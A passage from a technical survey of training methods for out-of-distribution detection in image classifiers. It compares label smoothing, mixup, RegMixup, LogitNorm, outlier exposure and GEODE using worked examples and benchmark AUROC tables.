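The effect of label smoothing also depends on the detector. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how far an input's features lie from the nearest training example in each of several layers. They argue that smoothing pulls familiar inputs towards the training examples faster than it pulls unfamiliar ones. If smoothing shrinks a familiar input's distance from 1 to 0.3 and an unfamiliar input's distance from 2 to 1.2, the unfamiliar input goes from twice as far away to four times as far away.

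Label smoothing with α = 0.1 improved this detector in most tests. With SVHN as the in-distribution data, AUROC rose from 0.722 to 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.857 to 0.906 on photographs of faces. The networks were small, with three fully connected layers or a LeNet design, so the result may not hold for modern networks.

Some of the "unfamiliar" sets were covariate-shifted versions of the familiar data. One consisted of clothing pictures flipped left to right, for which smoothing raised AUROC from 0.698 to 0.730. Flipping a picture does not change the type of clothing it shows, so the higher AUROC here means the detector is better at flagging pictures it should accept.

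### Label smoothing and misclassified pictures

An operator can also use a detector score for selective classification, which means rejecting pictures that the classifier has probably mislabelled. Unlike in OOD rejection, every picture belongs to a known class, and the aim is to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing consistently made MSP worse at this task. They tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a network that labels every pixel of street scenes. To keep errors to 1% of accepted predictions, the ImageNet models trained with smoothing have to reject almost every picture.

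Their explanation starts from the gradient of the loss. Let π_k be the network's probability for class k and t_k the true probability that such a picture belongs to class k. The slope of the ordinary loss with respect to logit k is π_k − t_k. Smoothing replaces t_k with (1 − α)t_k + α/K, which adds the following term to the slope:

α(t_k − 1/K)

Training moves each logit against the slope of the loss, so a positive term in that slope pushes the logit down. For the predicted class, t_k is the probability that the prediction is right. Smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down harder when the prediction is more likely to be right.

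Suppose a network with ten classes labels two pictures "dog" with the same confidence, but the label has a 99% chance of being right for the first and a 40% chance for the second. With α = 0.1, label smoothing adds a downward push of 0.1 × (0.99 − 0.1) = 0.089 for the first and 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.1) = 0.030 for the second. The network loses more confidence in the better prediction, which makes MSP a worse guide to which prediction to reject. This argument applies only where the network fits the data imperfectly, because smoothing preserves the order of the true probabilities, and a network that matched the smoothed targets perfectly would preserve it too.

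Covariate shift makes the effect larger. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest MSP.

| Training | Photographs accepted | Share mislabelled | Sketches accepted | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,940 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
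| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |

Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate over the whole mixture. But among the most confident predictions, the share of errors rose from about 2% with ordinary training to 10% with α = 0.3.

### Logit normalisation after training

Xia and colleagues could undo most of this damage without retraining. They replaced MSP with the largest logit divided by the length of the whole logit vector v:

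score = max over k of v_k / ‖v‖_p, where ‖v‖_p = (Σ |v_k|^p)^(1/p)

They chose the power p using validation images. With p = 2, the logits (4, 1, 0) give a score of 4/√17 = 0.97. Adding 1 to each logit gives (5, 2, 1), which has the same softmax probabilities but a lower score of 5/√30 = 0.91. Normalisation therefore lowers the score of a prediction whose top logit is unusually high for its MSP.

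In networks trained with label smoothing, wrong predictions tend to have a higher top logit than right ones with the same MSP, because smoothing lowered the top logits of right predictions more. Normalisation uses this difference to rank the errors lower. It barely changed the results of networks trained without smoothing, in which right and wrong predictions with the same MSP had similar top logits.

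In practice, Xia and colleagues subtract the mean logit before normalising, which would cancel the shift in the example above. They report that the mean is close to zero anyway and that a few large logits dominate both scores, so the explanation is approximate. They leave the effect of label smoothing on other kinds of rejection to future work. Their gradient argument does not carry over directly to an aeroplane given to a cat-and-dog classifier, because neither label is right.

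### Mixup and CutMix

Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two pictures and of their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. This α is separate from the smoothing strength above. A small α usually puts λ close to 0 or 1, so one picture dominates, while a large α keeps λ near one half. A blend of 70% dog and 30% cat has the label 0.7 "dog" and 0.3 "cat".

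CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and uses the same formula for the label, with λ as the share of pixels from the first picture. Pasting a 16 × 16-pixel piece of a cat into a 32 × 32-pixel picture of a dog covers a quarter of it, so the label is 0.75 "dog" and 0.25 "cat".

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, showed that mixup includes a form of label smoothing. Let θ be the weight of the dominant picture in each blend and θ̄ its average. Mixup is then equivalent to replacing each picture x and label y with

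x̄ + θ̄(x − x̄) and ȳ + θ̄(y − ȳ)

and adding random noise that averages to zero. Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the training set. If all classes are equally common, the new label is a smoothed label of strength 1 − θ̄. When λ is uniform between 0 and 1, θ̄ is 0.75 and the smoothing strength is 0.25. With α = 0.2, a typical choice for mixup, the strength is about 0.1, which gives the same targets of 0.91 and 0.01 as in the earlier example with ten classes.

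Mixup's noise on the pictures penalises steep slopes in the network's output, as in training with input noise, but it is correlated with noise on the labels. Blending a cat picture into another picture also adds some "cat" to the label, so the network learns a gradual change between classes instead of a flat output. Carratino and colleagues also note that mixup trains the network on pictures shrunk towards the average. Shrinking test pictures in the same way improved accuracy and calibration.

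Mixup raises uncertainty on familiar pictures as well as unfamiliar ones. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in *RegMixup* that λ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network hardly ever trains on an unmixed picture with a label of 1. It learns to spread its probability over several classes for every input. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet with mixup was uncertain about nearly everything, which made familiar and unfamiliar pictures harder to tell apart. Mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.6% to 81.7% but lowered AUROC on SVHN from 96.0% to 87.5%.

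A test at fixed thresholds can give the opposite impression. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies defences against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data, such as faces, from a model. A model trained with mixup was less confident about people outside its training set and rejected more of them at a range of confidence thresholds. This is compatible with Pinto and colleagues' results, because a model that is less confident about everyone also rejects more strangers at a fixed threshold. To accept 95% of familiar faces, an operator would have to lower the threshold, which could cancel the benefit.

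Mixup's effect varies greatly between detectors. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), adding mixup lowered AUROC by 3.6 points for MSP, 15.3 for energy and 21.0 for ODIN, a detector that divides the logits by a large constant and slightly alters the input before computing the maximum probability. It raised AUROC by 2.5 points for nearest-neighbour distance. Label smoothing similarly harmed some detectors and usually helped one based on feature distances. Training recipes that combine several such methods can also compress the features, as "Comparisons across training recipes and detectors" describes.

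*CutMix* (2019) found that training with CutMix clearly improved accuracy on ImageNet pictures with parts covered up, while mixup helped only marginally. This is a narrow test of tolerance, because covering part of a picture resembles what CutMix does in training. Models trained with CutMix also resisted adversarial attacks better than those trained with mixup.

For rejection, *Semantic Equivariant Mixup* (2023) compared the two methods using MSP, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and SVHN and LSUN (pictures of scenes) as the unfamiliar data. CutMix's AUROC was up to 9.9 points higher in six of the eight comparisons and up to 6.2 points lower in the other two.

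The same paper proposes an extra loss term that makes a blended picture's features match the same blend of the original pictures' features. If a blend is 70% dog and 30% cat, its features should be 0.7 times the dog's features plus 0.3 times the cat's. Adding this term to mixup raised AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 3.5 points on average. It also raised a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by 2.1 points when added to mixup and by 0.5 points when added to CutMix. This suggests that blending pictures need not harm detection as much as plain mixup does.

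Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, tested common regularisation methods on corrupted and unfamiliar images, using CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They concluded that some of these methods, which need little computation, were strong baselines for robustness and uncertainty estimation, even though they were designed to improve ordinary accuracy.

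### RegMixup

RegMixup adds the ordinary loss on clean pictures back to the mixup loss:

Loss = CE(p(xᵢ), yᵢ) + η CE(p(x̃ᵢ), ỹᵢ)

CE is cross-entropy. Pinto and colleagues found that η = 1 works well. The first term trains the network to be confident about a clean picture of a dog, and the second trains it to be uncertain about a blend of a dog and a cat. Ordinary mixup uses only blended pictures for both purposes, so strong blends hurt its accuracy on clean ones.

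When Pinto and colleagues restored the clean loss, the best α in their tests rose from about 0.2 to 10 or 20. At α = 10, λ falls between about 0.36 and 0.64 in 80% of blends, so most blends contain a substantial share of both pictures. They argue that these heavy blends resemble unfamiliar inputs, and that training on them creates a region of high uncertainty between the classes. The argument is most convincing for unfamiliar pictures that combine features of known classes, and less so for pictures such as an aeroplane, which does not look like a mixture of a cat and a dog.

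The table gives their results for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 76.6% | 88.6% | 96.0% | 86.4% |
| Mixup | 97.0% | 81.7% | 83.2% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| RegMixup | 97.5% | 83.1% | 89.6% | 96.7% | 90.2% |

RegMixup kept mixup's gains in accuracy and improved the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, which mixup had made worse. It took about 1.5 times as long to train as an ordinary network, compared with 1.2 times for mixup.

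AugMix was much more accurate than RegMixup on CIFAR-10-C, at 90.0%, but RegMixup was more accurate on CIFAR-10.2, a new sample of ordinary photographs, at 88.1% against 85.9%. Pinto and colleagues suggest that AugMix has an advantage on CIFAR-10-C because its alterations resemble the artificial corruptions used there.

The changes were smaller on ImageNet. RegMixup raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.4% to 39.8%, but mixup alone achieved most of that gain, reaching 39.1%. RegMixup raised AUROC on ImageNet-O, a difficult set of unfamiliar pictures, only from 56.0% to 57.1%.

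The OpenOOD v1.5 comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows that the choice of detector can reverse the benefit. The table gives AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs.

| Familiar data and training | MSP, near | MSP, far | ASH, near | ASH, far | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200, ordinary | 83.34% | 90.13% | 82.38% | 93.90% | 86.37% |
| ImageNet-200, RegMixup | 84.13% | 90.81% | 79.38% | 92.74% | 87.25% |
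| ImageNet-1K, ordinary | 76.02% | 85.23% | 78.17% | 95.74% | 76.18% |
| ImageNet-1K, RegMixup | 77.04% | 86.31% | 78.45% | 95.35% | 76.68% |

On ImageNet-200, RegMixup gave the best near-OOD result with MSP of all the augmentation methods compared, but it lowered ASH's result by three points. ASH keeps only an input's largest features, so it may work less well if training on blended images spreads the evidence for a class over more features. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. On ImageNet-1K, RegMixup hardly changed ASH's results.

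Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy on a mixture of clean and covariate-shifted ImageNet images. RegMixup raised it from 54.4% to 55.6%, less than the 57.5% that AugMix reached. In the full-spectrum test, RegMixup raised near-OOD AUROC from 60.8% to 61.3% with MSP and from 61.2% to 64.7% with SHE, but it lowered far-OOD AUROC with SHE from 83.0% to 81.2%.

Blends can also serve as examples of unfamiliar inputs. *BootOOD* (2025) blends the features of two familiar pictures, marks the result as unfamiliar rather than giving it a blended label, and trains a separate output to recognise it by its shorter feature vector. For example, if two class centres have length 1 and are at right angles, the point halfway between them has length 0.71. The classifier trains only on real pictures with ordinary labels, which avoids the main drawback of mixup.

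### LogitNorm

Softened labels limit the size of the logits indirectly. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces LogitNorm, which acts on their length directly. Doubling the logits (4, 1, 0) cuts the loss from 0.066 to 0.003 without changing the decision, so ordinary training keeps lengthening them. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found that the logits for unfamiliar SVHN pictures grew along with those for familiar pictures, so MSP approached 1 for both.

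LogitNorm divides the logits f by their length ‖f‖ and by a temperature τ before computing the loss:

Loss = −log( e^(f_y/(τ‖f‖)) / Σᵢ e^(fᵢ/(τ‖f‖)) )

The logits (4, 1, 0) have length √17, or about 4.12. With τ = 1, the normalised logits are (0.97, 0.24, 0) and the loss is 0.62. Doubling the original logits also doubles their length, so the normalised logits and the loss stay the same. The network can lower the loss only by changing the direction of the logits, for instance by reducing the second logit relative to the first.

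Wei and colleagues show that, with K classes and temperature τ, the loss cannot fall below log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−2/τ)). With ten classes and τ = 1, this bound is about 0.80 even for a perfect classifier, and a bound that high can make training difficult. They used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which makes the bound practically zero.

LogitNorm normalises the logits only during training. The detector then computes MSP from the original logits, so it can still use their length. Xia and colleagues tested the reverse, training on the original logits and normalising them afterwards.

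Wei and colleagues compared LogitNorm with a simpler method, which adds a penalty on logit length to the ordinary loss. The table shows the average logit length for familiar CIFAR-10 pictures and for SVHN, along with the FPR95 for MSP averaged over six unfamiliar datasets.

| Training | Length, CIFAR-10 | Length, SVHN | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% |
| Length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% |
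| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% |

The penalty made all the logit vectors short and left those for familiar and unfamiliar pictures almost equally long. With LogitNorm, the vectors for familiar pictures were about three times as long as those for unfamiliar ones. If vectors of the LogitNorm lengths pointed as directly as possible at one of the ten classes, the MSP would be 0.35 for the familiar picture and 0.16 for the unfamiliar one. With the lengths from ordinary training, both would be above 0.999.

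These low probabilities are useful for ranking inputs but misleading if an operator reads them literally. LogitNorm raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.2 to 67.0 percentage points. Dividing all the logits by one constant, chosen on familiar validation images, reduced the gap to 0.4 points, slightly better than the 0.7 points for ordinary training with the same correction.

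LogitNorm also helped other detectors on CIFAR-10. FPR95 fell from 26.8% to 19.1% with energy and from 40.3% to 13.0% with ODIN. Gains on CIFAR-100 varied more. With MSP, FPR95 fell from 79.1% to 46.0% on SVHN but only from 81.1% to 80.2% on Places365. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images hardly changed (94.7% against 94.8%). The main experiments did not measure accuracy under covariate shift. Shortening the logits alone does not change the predicted label, so any effect on tolerance would have to come from changes in the features.

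LogitNorm's benefit did not carry over fully to larger datasets. Zhang and colleagues compared it with MSP on an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm raised near-OOD AUROC from 88.03% to 92.33%. On ImageNet-1K, it lowered near-OOD AUROC from 76.02% to 74.62% but raised far-OOD AUROC from 85.23% to 91.54%.

### Extended LogitNorm

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute some of LogitNorm's weaknesses to feature collapse. They found that LogitNorm squeezes the features of familiar pictures into a few directions, which discards information that other detectors might use. They also found that the length of the logits is roughly proportional to the length of the feature vector, so dividing by the logits' length is close to dividing by the feature vector's length. LogitNorm therefore uses distance from the origin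 of feature space as a measure of confidence.

Extended LogitNorm divides by the average distance to the decision boundaries instead. A decision boundary is the set of feature vectors for which two classes have equal logits. If c is the predicted class, z the feature vector and w_i the last-layer weights for class i, the new divisor is

D(z) = average over i ≠ c of |f_c − f_i| / ‖w_c − w_i‖

and the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of the logits f/D(z). There is no temperature to tune.

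If the weights of the predicted class differ from those of each of the other two classes by a vector of length 2, the earlier logits (4, 1, 0) give distances to the two boundaries of 3/2 = 1.5 and 4/2 = 2, so D is 1.75. Dividing the logits by D gives (2.29, 0.57, 0) and a loss of 0.25. If the features double in length and the last layer has no constant terms, the logits and D also double, so the loss stays the same.

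Ding and colleagues argue that this prevents collapse because the divisor can be zero in many places. In LogitNorm, the approximate divisor is zero only at the origin. With 512 features and ten classes, the new divisor is zero across a space of 503 dimensions. The argument is weak, because neither loss rewards a smaller divisor in itself. Their measurements are better evidence. The features of a CIFAR-10 network varied in more directions with Extended LogitNorm than with LogitNorm.

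The table gives AUROC with MSP as the detector. The networks are ResNet-18s, except for the ResNet-50s on ImageNet-1K.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary | LogitNorm | Extended LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03% | 92.33% | 92.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73% | 96.74% | 96.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27% | 78.47% | 79.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76% | 81.53% | 84.51% |
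| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34% | 82.66% | 83.06% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13% | 93.04% | 93.58% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.02% | 74.62% | 76.88% |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.23% | 91.54% | 93.19% |

Extended LogitNorm detected far-OOD inputs better than ordinary training on all four datasets. On near-OOD inputs, it recovered part or all of what LogitNorm had lost, but remained slightly worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

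The near-OOD gain on ImageNet-1K may not come from the new loss. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned an existing ResNet-50 for 30 more passes over the data, while the ordinary network had no extra training. In the ISH experiment, extra passes of ordinary training alone improved near-OOD detection. The gain is also an average over two near-OOD sets, only one of which improved. Compared with ordinary training, AUROC rose from 80.0% to 83.2% on NINCO but fell from 72.1% to 70.5% on SSB-hard.

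In their main experiments, Ding and colleagues report accuracy only on clean images. After 100 passes over CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.1% with ordinary training, 94.3% with LogitNorm and 94.5% with Extended LogitNorm. After 200 passes, Extended LogitNorm matched ordinary training at 95.1%. On ImageNet-200, Extended LogitNorm reached 87.1%, slightly higher than the 86.6% for ordinary training.

Extended LogitNorm works with a wider range of detectors than LogitNorm, which could sharply worsen results with ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large features. On CIFAR-10, Extended LogitNorm raised ReAct's near-OOD AUROC from 87.1% to 92.3%. SCALE performs well on ImageNet but poorly on CIFAR-10, where Extended LogitNorm raised its AUROC from 82.6% to 92.4% on near-OOD inputs and from 86.5% to 96.9% on far-OOD inputs. The near-OOD AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance rose less on CIFAR-10, from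 90.6% to 92.6%, and did not improve on CIFAR-100.

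## Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs

The methods described so far train the network almost entirely on familiar pictures. A more direct way to teach it to reject unfamiliar inputs is to add such inputs to the training data and penalise the network for being confident about them. These inputs can be random noise, photographs of other classes or artificial points in feature space.

### ReLU networks far from the training data

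Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) gave a mathematical reason to expect overconfidence, in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. They proved that multiplying almost any input x by a growing number α drives the confidence of a ReLU network, such as most of the image classifiers in the previous sections, towards 1. The proof goes as follows:

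1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. While this on-off pattern stays the same, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many convex regions.
2. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line. A straight line cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so from some point on it stays in one region for good.
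3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants. The class with the largest slope v_k·x gains on every other class at a steady rate.
4. Its lead therefore grows without limit, and softmax turns an unlimited lead into a probability of 1.

The proof assumes that no two classes have the same v_k within a region. Two slopes can then tie only for exceptional choices of x.

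Suppose the logits in the last region are 0.3α for dog, 0.1α for cat and 0 for rabbit. The probability of "dog" is 0.39 at α = 1, 0.84 at α = 10 and 0.997 at α = 30. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't prevent this, since a larger α restores the confidence. The energy score also fails if the leading class's logit has a positive slope, because the logit keeps rising with α and the input looks increasingly familiar.

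The theorem implies that no choice of weights can make an ordinary ReLU network uncertain everywhere far from its training data. It doesn't predict the network's confidence on any particular photo of an aeroplane, because pixel values have fixed limits and so real photographs can't be arbitrarily far from that data.

### Penalising confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed training on noise pictures as well as familiar ones. They made some by shuffling the pixels of training pictures and others from random pixel values, then smoothed them so that they contained larger shapes. The loss is

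Loss = CE(p(x), y) + λ max over ‖u − z‖ ≤ ε of log( max over k of p_k(u) )

averaged over familiar pictures x and noise pictures z. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. In the second, u is any picture within a distance ε of the noise, and the term is the logarithm of the highest class probability for u. With three classes, this logarithm is 0 when the network is certain and −1.10 when it gives each class a probability of one third, so minimising it pushes the prediction towards uncertainty.

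A simpler version penalises confidence only at z itself. The network could then be uncertain about each noise image but confident about another nearby. The inner maximisation searches for such neighbours with the same kind of gradient steps as adversarial training, but to find high confidence instead of a wrong label.

This can lower confidence in the part of the input space where pictures lie, but the theorem still applies to the trained network. The search may also miss the neighbour with the highest confidence, so failing to find a neighbour above 0.5, for example, doesn't prove that none exists.

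### Certified limits on confidence

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) replaced the search with a provable upper limit in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. Their method, interval bound propagation, allows every pixel of an outlier to change by up to ε and works out the range of values that each unit in the network could then take. Suppose two pixels equal 0.5 and can each change by 0.1, and a unit subtracts one from the other. Its output lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and a ReLU narrows the range to between 0 and 0.2. Repeating this through every layer gives an upper limit u_kl on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class l. The probability of class k is then at most

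1 / (1 + Σ over l ≠ k of exp(−u_kl))

If there are three classes and no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5, the classifier's confidence cannot exceed about 0.45 for any picture in the permitted range. Training minimises this upper limit for the outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained useful limits even on some datasets not used in training, without losing much accuracy on familiar pictures.

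The guarantee covers one given picture and all small pixel changes to it. The next unfamiliar picture may have a high limit on confidence, and an operator can find that limit only by computing it. A low limit doesn't prove that a picture is unfamiliar, since a network can also have low confidence on an ambiguous picture of a dog. The limit can also be far above the highest confidence that any permitted change could produce, because the method treats each unit's range separately and the ranges widen from layer to layer.

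### Outlier exposure and the energy margin

Noise looks nothing like most unfamiliar objects. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real pictures from other datasets instead. Their loss for a classifier is

Loss = CE(p(x_in), y) + β CE(p(x_out), u)

Here x_in is a familiar picture with label y, x_out is an outlier, and u gives every class the same probability. The coefficient β sets the strength of the second term.

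Suppose an aeroplane used as an outlier has the logits (4, 1, 0) for dog, cat and rabbit. The second term of the loss is then 2.40, and its minimum is log 3, or 1.10. The slope of this term with respect to each logit is the class's probability minus one third, which gives 0.60 for dog, −0.29 for cat and −0.32 for rabbit. Training therefore lowers the dog logit and raises the other two. The slopes add up to zero, so if the logits could move freely, they would converge to their average, 1.67.

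Equal logits give the lowest possible MSP, but softmax ignores their overall level, so this loss doesn't control the energy. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the energy score, therefore trained on energy directly:

Loss = CE(p(x_in), y) + λ [ max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))² ]

The first term in the brackets penalises a familiar picture whose energy is above the margin m_in, and the second penalises an outlier whose energy is below m_out. Each term is zero otherwise. Without the margins, training could keep lowering the energy of familiar pictures and raising the energy of outliers indefinitely.

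With an illustrative m_out of −2, the aeroplane's energy of −4.07 gives a penalty of 4.27. The penalty's slope with respect to each logit is proportional to that class's probability, so training pushes all three logits down, the dog logit by far the most. The table shows where each outlier term would take the logits if it could move them freely in small steps.

| | Dog | Cat | Rabbit | MSP | Energy |
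|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | −4.07 |
| Outlier exposure | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.33 | −2.77 |
| Energy margin | 1.56 | 0.58 | −0.18 | 0.64 | −2.00 |

The energy margin leaves the classifier fairly confident that the aeroplane is a dog, because the margin loss depends only on the energy. An operator should therefore normally use the energy score with energy-margin training. In a real network, many pictures share the same weights, so each picture's logits can't move independently of the others' as they do here.

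### Mixed and synthetic outliers

Mixture outlier exposure (MixOE) blends a familiar picture with an outlier and blends their targets in the same proportion. The outlier's target is split equally among the familiar classes. With three classes, a blend of 70% dog and 30% aeroplane, where the aeroplane is the outlier, has a target of 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for each of the other two classes. This trains the network to become gradually less confident as inputs change from familiar pictures to outliers.

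Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added a term that makes the logits for a blend of two pictures match the same blend of the pictures' logits. They fine-tuned networks to classify bird species, butterfly species or aircraft types, using web photographs as training outliers. Adding the term to MixOE raised AUROC on birds from 99.3% to 99.8% but lowered classification accuracy from 84.9% to 79.6%. On aircraft, it slightly improved both measures.

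Other methods create outliers in feature space instead of collecting pictures of them. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features, draws random points from it and keeps the least likely ones as virtual outliers. If one feature of dog pictures has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a virtual outlier might have a value of 0.4 or 3.6 for that feature. The last layer converts each virtual outlier into logits, and an extra loss term trains the network to separate the outliers' energy from that of familiar pictures.

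*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) drops the Gaussian assumption. It finds training examples unusually far from their nearest neighbours, adds noise to their features and keeps the resulting points that lie farthest out. These points should fall just outside the familiar classes, whatever shape those classes have in feature space.

### Benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods in OpenOOD v1.5. The outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes for CIFAR, and for ImageNet-200 they came from the 800 ImageNet classes outside that subset. The table gives AUROC for ResNet-18s. The MSP and energy columns show results for networks with ordinary training.

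| Familiar data | Unfamiliar inputs | MSP | Energy | VOS | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03% | 87.58% | 87.70% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73% | 91.21% | 90.83% | 96.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27% | 80.91% | 80.93% | 88.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76% | 79.77% | 81.32% | 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34% | 82.50% | 82.51% | 84.84% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13% | 90.86% | 91.00% | 89.02% |

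Outlier exposure gave large near-OOD gains on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-200, it raised near-OOD AUROC by only 1.5 points and lowered far-OOD AUROC by 1.1 points. Accuracy on clean, familiar images fell by about half a point on each dataset. Accuracy can fall much more under covariate shift, as the section "Conflict between tolerating shifts and rejecting unfamiliar inputs" describes.

VOS scored almost the same on near-OOD inputs as the energy score did on an ordinary network, so its virtual outliers added little there. NPOS reached 94.49% on ImageNet-200's far-OOD sets, higher than any post-hoc detector on an ordinary network, but only 79.40% on the near-OOD sets.

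Training on real outliers doesn't guarantee a gain either. Three other methods, including MixOE, were trained on the same CIFAR outliers and reached 88.7% to 91.0% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets. One of them, UDG, reduced accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 68.1%.

Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K. With 1,000 familiar classes, they found it hard to assemble training outliers that didn't overlap with the test outliers, and no existing method of this kind had succeeded at that scale.

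### GEODE and the boundary of the familiar classes

Outlier exposure may work because the outliers cover enough of the space of unfamiliar inputs for the network to recognise others like them, or because they mainly correct its behaviour at the edge of the familiar classes. In *GEODE*, Abrahao (2026) argues for the second explanation.

Abrahao first measured the features of several groups of pictures in an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. Features of the training outliers were 0.83 times as long as those of familiar pictures, and their average cosine similarity to the nearest class mean was 0.71. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at a right angle.) The near-OOD test pictures had almost the same values, 0.84 and 0.72. This match is not very surprising, since one of the two near-OOD sets, Tiny ImageNet, comes from the same parent collection as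 the outliers. It is consistent with the boundary account, but also with the simpler explanation that the training outliers resemble the test ones.

Abrahao then trained networks on outliers with different levels of similarity to the familiar classes.

| Cosine similarity of outliers | Number of outliers | Near-OOD AUROC | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0 | 88.03% | 95.22% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,289 | 88.82% | 87.93% |
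| 0.7 to 0.85 | 15,526 | 93.99% | 93.68% |
| 0.85 to 1 | 13,035 | 94.45% | 94.41% |
| All | 29,850 | 94.14% | 94.24% |

Training on the most similar outliers worked as well as training on the full set, with less than half the pictures. But the middle group was only half a point behind, and the least similar group may have done badly because it was so small. Abrahao acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of similarity from that of sample size, and calls it qualitative evidence. The experiment also measured only near-OOD detection, where outliers close to the familiar classes should help most. A wider range of outliers could still matter for far-OOD inputs.

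GEODE tries to get the same effect without real outliers. In each training step, it

1. shuffles each feature separately among the pictures in the batch, which produces combinations that belong to no class;
2. computes the cosine similarity s between each shuffled vector and the nearest class mean;
3. sets a target length t = s² α r, where r is the average length of familiar features and α is usually 0.2; and
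4. adds the squared difference between the vector's length and t to the loss.

If a dog's features are (3, 0) and a cat's are (0, 3), shuffling can produce (3, 3) or (0, 0). With r = 6, a shuffled vector with s = 0.9 has a target length of 0.97, and one with s = 0.1 has a target length of 0.012. Shorter feature vectors lead to smaller differences between logits, which lowers MSP. Pulling every shuffled vector to zero would have a similar effect, but Abrahao argues that this distorts the distances that nearest-neighbour detectors use. On CIFAR-10, a zero target raised the AUROC of MSP by 3.8 points but lowered the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance by 0.3 points. The variable target raised them by 1.4 and 0.5 points, respectively.

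A second term, which GEODE uses only on CIFAR-10, penalises familiar pictures whose features are shorter than average.

The formula fits the boundary account less well than Abrahao suggests. Real outliers had features about 83% as long as those of familiar inputs, whereas GEODE's target is never more than 20% of the familiar length. Shuffled features had an average cosine similarity of 0.096, which corresponds to a target of about 0.2%. GEODE therefore pulls most of its artificial outliers almost to zero, far below the length of real ones.

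The table gives near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10. It includes PFS (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trains on real outliers and pushes their features into directions that don't affect the last layer's output.

| Training | MSP | Energy | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.03% | 87.58% | 90.64% |
| GEODE | 90.30% | 92.30% | 89.04% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 93.44% | 88.93% |
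| PFS | 93.75% | 93.74% | 14.38% |
| Outlier exposure and GEODE | 95.02% | 95.28% | 94.79% |

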